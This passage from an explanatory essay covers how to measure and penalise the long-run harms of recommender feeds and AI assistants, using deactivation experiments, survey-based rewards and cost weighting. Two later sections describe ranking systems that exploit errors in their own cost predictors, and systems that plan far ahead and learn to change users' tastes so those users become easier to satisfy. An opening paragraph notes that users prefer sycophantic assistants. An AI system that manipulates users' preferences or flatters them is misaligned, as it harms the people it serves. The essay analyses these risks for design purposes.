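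Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that easy understanding from an assistant raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A statistical analysis supports this, since the smaller lead accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers didn't vary the lead directly, so something else could have caused both changes. The drop is also small, and they had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Three weeks is too short to show whether people who enjoy their friends' company less eventually see less of them.

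Assistants can help relationships too. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an assistant felt more confident when they had the real one. A company might therefore let users choose between a supportive assistant and a more critical one. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

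All of these measures come from the person who used the assistant. To learn whether the other person received an apology and thought it sincere, researchers could recruit both people in a dispute, give one of them an assistant, and survey both a month later.

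## Why are long-run costs hard to trace to a system?

If an assistant advises a user about a quarrel, a survey a month after the quarrel could show whether the two people had made up, but not whether they would still be speaking in a year or whether they would have fallen out without the advice.

Well-being also changes slowly, while companies optimise in fast cycles, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. Suppose a ranking change in January leads some users to see less of their friends, and by autumn they are lonely. By then the company has changed its ranking dozens more times, and nothing in its records connects the loneliness with the January change. It could keep a random group of users on the old ranking until autumn, but would need another such group for every change it wanted to check. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence about assistants'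 long-term effects usually arrives after developers have finished a model, and rarely influences the objectives or data they use.

Meanwhile, other things in people's lives also affect them. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager who starts eating differently. The cause may be the bodies in her Instagram feed, but it may also be a breakup or a new fitness programme, which Instagram has no record of. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since people who are already struggling may turn to social media.

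### Paying people to leave

Randomly assigning users to two groups controls for competing causes, because events such as breakups and fitness programmes will be about equally common in both groups. Economists have therefore measured the effect of a whole platform by paying randomly chosen users to stay off it.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The well-being results cover about 1,600 people. Those who deactivated reported higher well-being, and spent more time both watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

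Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with Meta before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel they were in a study about quitting. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away.

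In September and again after the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements:

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
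| Emotional state index | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Depression | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Anxiety | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Total time on phone apps | 9 minutes less a day | No significant change |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, they are equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook improved the index about 22 percent as much as the average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent as much. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

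The experiment mostly compared each platform with other apps rather than with time offline. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but about three-quarters of that time went to other apps on their phones. The results might have been different if they had spent that time offline.

A comparison group was essential because emotional state in the control groups dropped by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election. If the researchers had only surveyed the people who left Facebook, before and after they left, leaving would have seemed to make them slightly worse off, because the benefit was smaller than the effect of the election. Allcott and colleagues also tried the usual non-experimental methods on their data, comparing different users with one another and following the same users over time. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the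 wrong sign.

### How many people does a test need?

Random assignment prevents other causes from biasing the result, but those causes still add noise. In the 2020 sample, Republicans' emotional state was 0.48 standard deviations better than Democrats', after allowing for other demographic differences, which is eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. Even with nearly 20,000 people, the group that left Facebook happened to start with a worse average mood, and the researchers had to correct for this using the first survey.

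A short calculation shows how many people a test needs to detect an effect through this noise. If two groups each have n people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the effect d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 comes from the first requirement and 0.84 from the second. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

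people needed in each group ≈ 15.7/d²

| Effect to detect | Standard deviations | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 | 215 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 | 9,300 |
| A ranking change with a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook | 0.006 | 436,000 |

The formula squares the effect, so detecting an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people. Surveying people beforehand reduces the number required somewhat, because researchers can then subtract differences that already existed.

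A large platform has enough users for the sample size in the last row, but those users also have to answer a survey. In the Facebook experiment, 0.17 percent of the people who received an invitation completed the final survey. At that rate, a company would have to invite about 520 million people to get two groups of 436,000. More people would presumably agree to a study that didn't ask them to quit. But only about 6 percent clicked on the invitation, and even if everyone who clicked had finished, the company would need to invite about 14 million people to test one ranking change.

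Engagement is much easier to measure than well-being, because logs record it for everyone in a test. Pinterest, for example, could detect a change in time spent of well under 1 percent. A company might survey 10,000 people in each group about their well-being and find no significant difference. But if the true effect were 0.006, a test of that size would detect it only about 7 percent of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Ten such changes, if their effects added up, could do as much harm as using Facebook does on this estimate, without a test detecting harm from any of them.

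### Who answers, and what their answers mean

People asked how often they felt anxious in the past four weeks have to summarise a month from memory, and their mood that day may affect the answer. Timing was a particular risk in the 2020 experiment because the final survey opened the day after the election and ran for two weeks, during which news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner. People who had left the platforms for the full six weeks generally answered sooner than the control group, so a reaction to the news could have looked like an effect of quitting. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the date of each answer and found little change in the results.

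The estimated effect also depends on which question is asked. A company that asked Facebook users only about happiness would have estimated an effect of 0.064. If it had asked only about anxiety, it would have estimated 0.028 and been unable to rule out zero. The three questions were part of a long survey about politics, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that another survey might have produced different answers. Participants knew how long they had been off the platform, so their expectations may also have affected their answers.

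Standard questionnaires don't solve these problems. Psychologists design them to work the same way across years and situations, so van der Maden and colleagues think they may be a poor fit for products that change quickly. A company also can't keep interrupting people to ask how they are. It can't simply use behaviour instead, because research on how well behaviour matches reported well-being is limited and inconclusive.

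The people who answer are also unusual. Of 10.6 million Facebook users invited to one study, 673,388 clicked the invitation and 43,249 agreed to deactivate and completed the enrolment survey. The study included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, so it missed anyone who depended on Facebook too much to accept that price, such as a shopkeeper who finds most customers there. The participants were also more liberal and more active in civic life than users in general. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only for characteristics they have measured. If lonely people are less likely to answer and the survey doesn't measure loneliness, weighting by age and education won't correct for it.

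### What an average can hide

An average effect of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that a platform makes everyone slightly worse off, or that it makes 5 percent of users worse off by 0.8 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). Most people would consider the second case much more serious, but a company that looked only at the average couldn't tell the two apart.

The Instagram results give some reason to worry about this. Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24. For men of that age and for older users of both sexes, the estimates were less than half as large and could have been zero. On Facebook, by contrast, the effects were larger for people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed statistical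 significance. Dividing a sample in enough ways will produce a group with a large effect by chance. But an effect of 0.111 would be fairly easy to check, because by the formula above a new experiment would need only about 1,300 young women in each of its treatment and control groups.

Age and sex are easy to record, but they may not identify the people who suffer most. The earlier Facebook experiment found larger benefits for people who had been unhappier at the start, but the 2020 experiment detected no such difference on either platform. If vulnerability depends on something nobody measured, such as a recent bereavement, researchers can miss it however they divide the sample.

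### When everyone uses the product

All these experiments treat people individually. A student who leaves Instagram still attends a university where everyone else uses it. If students now arrange parties on Instagram, she hears about fewer of them. If they spend lunch looking at their phones, they do so whether or not she has an account. Students in the control group eat lunch with the same people, so this harm affects both groups and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

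Suppose that widespread use of an app lowers every student's well-being by 5 points, and that having an account raises it by 3. A student who leaves while the others stay drops from −2 to −5, so an experiment would show that the app benefits her by 3 points. But if the app didn't exist she would be at 0, so the app leaves her 2 points worse off overall.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked what payment each would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Then they described a larger study that would pay all participating students at the university to leave, and asked again. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone in the study leave, themselves included. The students had a financial reason to answer honestly,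 because their answers could determine real payments. The table gives the average answers of users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leave while other participants are also paid to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Have all participants leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have been better off if nobody had the app. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on the app, the most common reason was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the team's summary, adds that the average amount students were willing to pay to remove TikTok from their campus rose to $43 once those without accounts were included.

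When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, students still placed a high positive value on having them, which suggests that their answers didn't come from a general dislike of technology companies or phones. A stronger objection is that these sums reflect how students expected to feel after a month without TikTok, not how they actually felt. The larger study was also hypothetical for many of them. Students put the chance that it would go ahead for Instagram at about 45 percent, although those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platforms.

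To measure shared costs directly, researchers would have to change a product for whole communities. Facebook did something close to this in 2004 and 2005, when it opened to different colleges at different times. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used those dates to estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so the figure may not apply to the present product. A new experiment of this kind would need many campuses. Students at one university share the same exams and winter weather, so surveying another thousand of them adds less information than surveying a thousand elsewhere.

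### Predicting late harm from early measurements

A company that can't wait a year for results can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. It estimates from past data how strongly the two are linked. Suppose that for each extra 10 minutes users sleep a night in the first week, their mood a year later is 0.02 standard deviations better on average. If a new ranking gives users 10 more minutes of sleep a night, the company predicts that their mood will be 0.02 standard deviations better a year later.

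The prediction is reliable only if the ranking affects later mood entirely through sleep. Suppose the same ranking also shows fewer posts from friends. Some friendships lapse, which lowers mood by 0.05 over the year. The real effect is then −0.03, although the company predicted an improvement. Adding a second surrogate, such as messages between friends, would catch this harm. But the company can't tell from the early data whether another path is missing.

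The link between the surrogate and the outcome must also be causal, and it must still hold under the new ranking. People who sleep well may be happier because they have secure jobs, in which case more sleep would help others less than the data would lead us to expect. Pinterest's team faced this problem when it chose behaviours that predicted regular use, since people who save many Pins may have been keener to begin with. A system trained to raise the surrogate may also find ways to do so that don't improve the outcome.

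The Instagram experiment shows how total screen time could fail as a surrogate. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before, so screen time would have predicted no effect on their mood, but their reported mood improved by 0.041. If that small improvement is real, it must have come from what they did on their phones rather than how long they used them.

A company can test a surrogate by running a few long experiments, with some loss of privacy for users, and comparing the effects it predicted with the actual ones. A surrogate that passes is most trustworthy for changes similar to those tested. One that works for changes to notification timing may not work for a new kind of video.

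### Does social media harm people on average?

Researchers disagree about this partly because of these difficulties. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media has contributed substantially to the decline in young people's mental health. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, has questioned whether the evidence supports that claim.

Experiments provide the best evidence of harm. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effect was an improvement in all seven, with an average of 0.11 standard deviations when more precise studies were given more weight. Their own Facebook experiment also found an improvement, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges found harm using a different method, and the campus valuations suggest that experiments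 on individuals miss some of the harm.

Sceptics can point out that the estimated harm is smallest in the strongest studies. The largest of the earlier estimates, 0.47, came from a one-week study of 140 people. The Facebook experiment was far larger and more precise, and found an effect little more than half the average of the earlier estimates. The effect in the parallel Instagram experiment missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The phone bonuses described earlier also cut app use without detectably changing happiness, anxiety or depression. The political findings are inconsistent. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018, but *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect on people's negative opinions of opposing parties.

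Both sides can be right about their own evidence, because leaving a platform for five weeks is different from growing up among people who are all online. Between 2008 and 2022, an index of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram at that age was about 17 percent as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17 percent of the decline. The experiments make it unlikely that a few weeks of individual use causes large average harm to adults, but they can't establish the effects of long or universal use.

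Leaving the cost out takes a side in the dispute, because it sets the cost at zero. A designer who has to choose an estimate now would do better to weigh the possibilities. For example, they might think there is a 40 percent chance that the average harm is zero, a 40 percent chance that it is 0.06 standard deviations and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.11. The expected harm is then (0.4 × 0.06) + (0.2 × 0.11) = 0.046 standard deviations. A more sceptical designer would choose a lower number, but it would be close to zero only if they were almost certain that the sceptics are right.

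That figure describes a whole platform compared with whatever people would do instead, so a designer can't use it to decide which posts to move down. That decision requires evidence about particular harms, such as badly timed alerts or minutes that people regret. It is also easier to notice when an estimate of harm is too high, because users will complain within weeks that the feed has become dull, whereas the harm missed by a low estimate may go undetected for years. This is a reason to start with a somewhat higher estimate and lower it as evidence arrives.

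## How can a cost be written into the objective?

An estimate of harm affects what the system shows only after designers decide how to use it. They can subtract the estimated harm from an item's score, set a limit on it, rank items by predicted survey answers, or build the objective around a different idea of benefit. In the table, V is an item's predicted value to the user and C is its predicted cost.

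| Method | Formula | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a weighted cost | Maximise V − λC | Predictions of value and cost, and a weight λ | The weight is arbitrary |
| Cap the cost | Maximise V subject to C ≤ c | The same predictions, and a limit c | The limit is arbitrary, and harm below it is free |
| Reward survey answers | Maximise the predicted answer | Answers from many users | Few people answer, and the question misses later costs |
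| Replace the target | Maximise a model's estimate of real benefit | Choices, ratings and information about alternatives | The model's assumptions are wrong |

### A price or a limit

Suppose a feed has room for one of three videos. The designer can score each video as its value minus λ times its cost, and show the one with the highest score. The weight λ is the number of units of value the designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost.

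| | V | C | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 4 | −2 |
| Comedy sketch | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cookery lesson | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The prank scores highest when the weight λ is below 0.5, the sketch when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the cookery lesson when it is above 1.5. The choice of λ determines which video the user sees, so someone has to justify it. More viewing data won't settle what λ should be, because λ isn't a property of the videos.

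*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually choose such weights using test results, user surveys and their own judgement. Asking users what they would trade would give the weights a firmer basis. Suppose V counts enjoyable minutes and C counts regretted ones. If people would give up two enjoyable minutes to avoid one they regret, λ is 2. As with the price of an interruption, a single weight won't suit everyone.

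A cap limits the cost instead of weighting it. If the cap applies to the average cost over many visits, the feed can mix videos. With a cap of 4, the highest average value is 9, which comes from showing the prank half the time and the sketch half the time. With a cap of 3, the prank can appear only a quarter of the time, and the average value falls by half a unit to 8.5. Below a cap of 2, the feed has to mix the sketch with the cookery lesson, and lowering the cap by another unit reduces the average value by 1.5.

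These values, 0.5 and 1.5, are also the weights at which the winning video changes. A cap therefore implies a weight, λ, which is the benefit lost per unit by which the cap is tightened. A system can find λ by raising it slightly whenever recent costs exceed the cap and lowering it whenever they fall below the cap. With a cap of 3, λ would stay near 0.5 while the feed switched between the prank and the sketch.

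A limit may be easier to defend than a weight, since users can understand "no more than three regretted minutes an hour", but choosing the limit is still hard. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a system that maximised viewing time while protecting other responses, such as shares. Its designers found the limit hard to specify, so they kept λ fixed, which in practice meant choosing a weight.

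*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) compares weights from 0.00001 to 0.1 in a similar system. Larger weights reduced viewing time, as expected. The interactions the constraints were meant to protect did best at 0.0001, and higher weights made them worse because overly strong constraints interfered with learning. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger weight on well-being will always protect it better, although neither system tried to limit a harm.

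A cap on the average harm across users still allows a few of them to be harmed severely, so designers would also need a limit for each person.

### Rewarding survey answers

To use survey rewards, a company asks a sample of users about what they saw, trains a model to predict the answers, and ranks items by the predictions. These rewards don't need a separate cost term, because users can take the costs they notice into account in their answers.

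Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Below some videos, Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5 percent of views, and users click an answer on fewer than 2 percent of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, behavioural data would outweigh so few answers, so the team gave them a separate set of parameters within the model. They report that satisfaction measures improved in live tests and that the system is now in production.

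Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes another model trained on survey responses, which the company credits with higher engagement, retention and satisfaction. Meta asks users, "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

Neither question measures a long-run cost. Li and colleagues deliberately ask about the viewer's immediate experience, and someone can be satisfied with every video in a session that keeps them up until two in the morning. A platform might run a reflective survey the next day, asking whether the evening was well spent. But each answer would cover perhaps a hundred videos, so the model would need many more answers to learn which videos affected the viewer's judgment.

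The Kuaishou team compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they said satisfied them and less than usual with videos they said didn't, which suggests that they weren't answering at random. But a survey is useful only where it differs from engagement, so this agreement can't show that the questionnaire captures what engagement misses.

### Enrichment and temptation

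In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck replace the target altogether. They give each item two quantities, which differ from one user to another. Enrichment is the item's real value to the user, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = a × enrichment + (1 − a) × temptation

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and is low for people who choose mostly on impulse. One option, called the outside option, is always something off the platform. The recommender's objective is to maximise the total enrichment of whatever the user chooses, on or off the platform.

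Recommending only worthy items fails because people don't always choose them. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

In an invented example, a student has a = 0.25. On half her evenings the outside option is online gambling, with enrichment 0 and temptation 8, so its choice score is 6. On the other half it is exam revision, with enrichment 11 and temptation 0, so its score is 2.75. The platform doesn't know which kind of evening it is. The last three columns show the enrichment she ends up with:

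| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Gambling evenings | Revision evenings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | | | | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |

The documentary is the most enriching video, but she would choose gambling over it. The science show is the best recommendation because it is tempting enough that she would choose it on evenings when gambling is available, and it is still worth watching. Adding the cat videos to the list would cut her benefit from 6 to 1, because she would pick them instead. If gambling were available on fewer than about 45 percent of evenings, the platform would do best to recommend nothing.

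Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy over many rounds is "locally greedy". In each round, the platform recommends the remaining item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone, as in the last column. The theorem assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available.

The proof starts from the fact that users always pick the highest-scoring item in a list, so recommending a list is equivalent to recommending that one item. Suppose a strategy opens with the item that ranks fourth and is greedy from then on. If the user would have reached the fourth item anyway, moving it back to its place in the ranking changes only the order, not the total. If not, the strategy has used a round on the fourth item that it could have used on a better one. Either way, the greedy strategy does at least as well. Repeating the argument one round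 at a time extends the result to any number of rounds.

To use the method, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. Suppose the student's ratings put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment and 0.25 on temptation, and her choices reverse those weights. She rates the documentary 8, and its choice score is 4. The two scores add up to enrichment plus temptation, which is 12, and twice the difference between them is enrichment minus temptation, which is 8. The documentary's enrichment is therefore 10 and its temptation is 2. A real platform can't observe choice scores directly and doesn't know the weights, so it looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings and choices of many users.

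Outside options are harder to estimate, because the platform can observe only that the user chose something else. The researchers assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, and suggest brief surveys to estimate their average enrichment. They also assume that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score. This assumption is weak because people's most tempting alternatives may well be their least enriching ones. In the example, the platform would assume that when the student turned down the documentary, she did something worth 5.5 on average. It would value the documentary at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.75 and recommend it, although she would actually get 5, which is less than she would get with no recommendation.

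Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, who chose from lists of 15 items for 50 rounds after a warm-up. They compared it with four recommenders that ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or past choices. Their method gave users the most enrichment whether the platform or the outside options were more enriching, even when it had to estimate the quantities from data. When the outside options were more tempting but less enriching, ranking by temptation alone gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment alone, because it kept them from choosing those options.

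They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were offered and passed over, so the researchers reconstructed plausible recommendations from the dates of the ratings. They fitted their model to this data, treated the fitted values as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of choices. Their recommender again did better than ranking by ratings or by choices. The films and ratings were real, but the simulated viewers followed the model's rule, so the test can't show whether real people follow it.

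The researchers say their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix than to X, Instagram or Facebook, because the method works by influencing which item a user picks. In a scrolling feed, a person has usually seen a post before they can decide whether to look at it, so recommending it almost guarantees that they consume it. Their main decision is when to stop scrolling, and the two-selves model describes that decision better.

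### Inferring value from behaviour

Many platforms have no ratings, but they record several kinds of behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) combined these to estimate the probability that a user valued each notification from Twitter. They needed one behaviour, the anchor, whose meaning they could assume in advance. They chose pressing the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody does this for a notification they value. They then inferred from patterns in the data what the other behaviours implied about value.

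Without any data on behaviour, the model gave each notification a 50 percent chance of being valuable. A click raised this to 65 percent, watching a video to 77 percent and a reply to 93 percent. Small errors in such a model can reverse what it infers. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, but an earlier version did not link these two actions. In that version, a click counted as evidence against value and the probability fell to 32 percent.

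The figure for replies illustrates a gap in the anchor, which doesn't record later regret, just as the negative weights in an ordinary ranking formula don't. The model would therefore probably count a quarrel that the user later regretted as valuable. An anchor that recorded later regret might change this, but few platforms collect one. The researchers checked only whether the model's inferences were plausible. They recommend further tests, such as comparing its estimates with survey answers.

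A platform that keeps the usual weighted sum still has to choose the weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg show that the best weight for users depends on two things. One is value-faithfulness, meaning how much more likely people are to respond in a given way to a better item than to a worse one. The other is the variance of the prediction, meaning how noisy it is:

best weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

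Suppose predicted survey answers have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1, while predicted likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The best weights are in the ratio 0.4 to 3, so likes get seven and a half times the weight of survey answers, although they are a less faithful sign of value. In the researchers' model, these weights put the better of two items first 77 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for weights based on faithfulness alone.

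They tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using data on six reactions. They assumed that a "love" reaction indicated real value and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. The formula's weights produced more value by this definition than weights based on faithfulness alone, or than Facebook's own, which gave every other reaction five times the weight of a like. They also led to less misinformation and more reputable sources, although the formula targeted neither. But "love" was a convenient proxy for value, and people can react with "love" to a post that does them no good.

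The formula gives little weight to a cost term for rare harms, because there are few examples to learn from and predictions are therefore noisy. It maximises how often the better item comes first, so it treats a trivial mistake like a disastrous one. A designer worried about rare but severe harm should use a higher weight than the formula gives, and collect more data to reduce the noise.

### Costs that build up over weeks

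The greedy strategy is optimal only if using one item doesn't change how the next one affects the user. This condition fails for lost sleep, habits and fading skills. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that recommenders should plan over long periods because people benefit from continuing to use a recommender, not from single items.

Suppose a late-night session adds 1 to a user's tiredness, and half of the tiredness fades by the next day:

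tiredness today = ½ × tiredness yesterday + late sessions today

cost today = (tiredness today)²

A single late session has a cost of 1 on the first day and a quarter of the previous day's cost on each day after, for a total of about 1.33. Five sessions spread over several months have a total cost of about 6.7. Five on consecutive nights have a total cost of about 14.8, more than twice as much, because tiredness accumulates. The user may watch the same videos in both cases, so no fixed cost per video can be right for both.

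The penalty has to depend on the user's state, here the tiredness f left over from earlier nights. One more session adds 1.33 × (1 + 2f) to the total cost if no others follow. That is 1.33 for a rested user and 3.8 on the fifth night in a row. A ranking model can still subtract this penalty from each item's score, but it needs an up-to-date record of f.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes a recommender that advises workers to rest or drink water and tracks each worker's health and trust over time. Its objective uses a λ between 0 and 1 to weigh lost health against lost working time. The paper compares planning a limited number of steps ahead with reinforcement learning, which learns a long-run policy from experience.

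A social media company would find the state harder to observe. It might infer tiredness from use after midnight, but a person who works nights would then look exhausted. It would also need months of data on how quickly people recover, and a mistake in the recovery rate would affect every later estimate. Occasionally asking users how they slept would correct some of these errors but would add another interruption.

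### Exploiting a faulty measure

A cost term rewards a system for finding items with a low predicted cost. Some of these items are harmless, but others are included only because the predictor underestimates their cost. The system finds more of these errors as it searches more candidates.

Suppose the best safe post has a value of 5 and no cost. Harmful posts have a value of 10 and a true cost of 10, so at λ = 1 their score should be 0. The predictor's estimates of their cost are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2. A harmful post outscores the safe one only if the predictor underestimates its cost by more than 5, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. The last column shows the results when the system adds a safety margin of two standard deviations to each harmful post's estimated cost.

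| Harmful posts among the candidates | Chance that one comes first | Chance with a safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. It would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen posts, but with a thousand harmful candidates, the feed would almost always put one of them first.

The safety margin works well here because the system has an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. It also penalises harmless posts whose cost is hard to predict. A post with a value of 8, no true cost and the same uncertainty would score 4 on average and rank below the safe post. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tests a related idea on short videos by estimating the uncertainty of various proxies for satisfaction. It reports that the resulting rankings matched questionnaire answers better than rankings based on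 the proxies alone.

A margin for random error won't help if the predictor makes the same mistake every time, such as missing sarcasm. Creators can learn to exploit that mistake. Milli, Pierson and Garg model two creators who manipulate users' responses to rank higher. Their efforts cancel out, so the ranking stays the same and both waste their time. This result depends on manipulation being equally hard for both. If people who post insults are better at disguising them than others are at avoiding being flagged by mistake, the insults will rise in the ranking.

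Another safeguard penalises a system for straying too far from an existing model, called the reference model. Li and colleagues start from a standard version of this objective:

maximise expected reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is large when the new model often shows items that the reference model rarely would. The best solution multiplies each item's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model shows a video 1 percent of the time, and an error gives it 2 points more reward than everything else. At β = 1, its share rises to about 7 percent, but at β = 0.25 it rises to 97 percent. A higher β limits the damage from errors but also preserves the reference model's faults, so a reference model trained on engagement would hold back the changes the surveys are meant to produce. Li and colleagues had to adapt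 the method because their system trains continuously and has no fixed reference model.

A system can also make no recommendation when it is unsure. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) tested this for leisure trips, where a disappointed visitor can't recover the travel time. They simulated 250 travellers in an invented city. An ordinary recommender left 40 percent of them worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, and 44 percent better off. When the recommender could suggest only places with an expected regret below a set limit, 31 percent were worse off and 52 percent better off. The limit also closed about half the gap in average benefit per trip between the ordinary recommender and one that knew people's preferences perfectly. Very strict limits did worse because they also blocked good suggestions. The travellers followed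 rules written by the researchers, so the gains may differ in size for real people.

Whichever safeguard a company uses, it can't judge success by the predictor that the system optimises, because the system can appear to improve by exploiting the predictor's errors. The company needs a measure that isn't used in training, such as a survey of randomly chosen users. Milli, Belli and Hardt also suggest revising a measure if more users complain or leave after the company adopts it. Even these checks can fail if the system plans over weeks and changes what people want until they no longer object to what it shows them. Designers could penalise such preference shifts, but they would first have to decide whether the user's old or new preferences should count.

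## Which of a person's preferences should the system serve?

A feed can raise its score by finding items that suit a person's tastes, or by changing those tastes until they are easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for them, and others because people who hold them click more eagerly or more predictably. A system trained to maximise clicks can learn to change people's tastes if doing so leads to more clicks, even if its engineers didn't intend it.

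Suppose a man watches one video a day. He values woodworking videos at 5 points each and angry political commentary at 2. If he watches commentary for three days, he comes to value it at 8, and the change is permanent. A system that adds up his satisfaction would compare these totals:

| Days the system plans for | Woodworking every day | Commentary every day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |
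| 10 | 50 | 62 |
| 30 | 150 | 222 |

If the system changes him, it loses 9 points over the first three days and gains 3 extra points on every later day, so a system that plans more than six days ahead will change him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for simple models in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back. If the changed person can be more satisfied on average in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them.

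This is awkward for designers, because costs that build up over weeks, such as lost sleep, are a good reason to plan further ahead. Short horizons aren't safe either. A system that looks one click ahead won't sacrifice points today to change the man's tastes, but it may still change them by accident if he clicks on one sensational title and it responds with more of the same. It also can't learn from slow damage, such as the loss of trust that follows when clickbait increases engagement. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

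### Simulating a recommender before release

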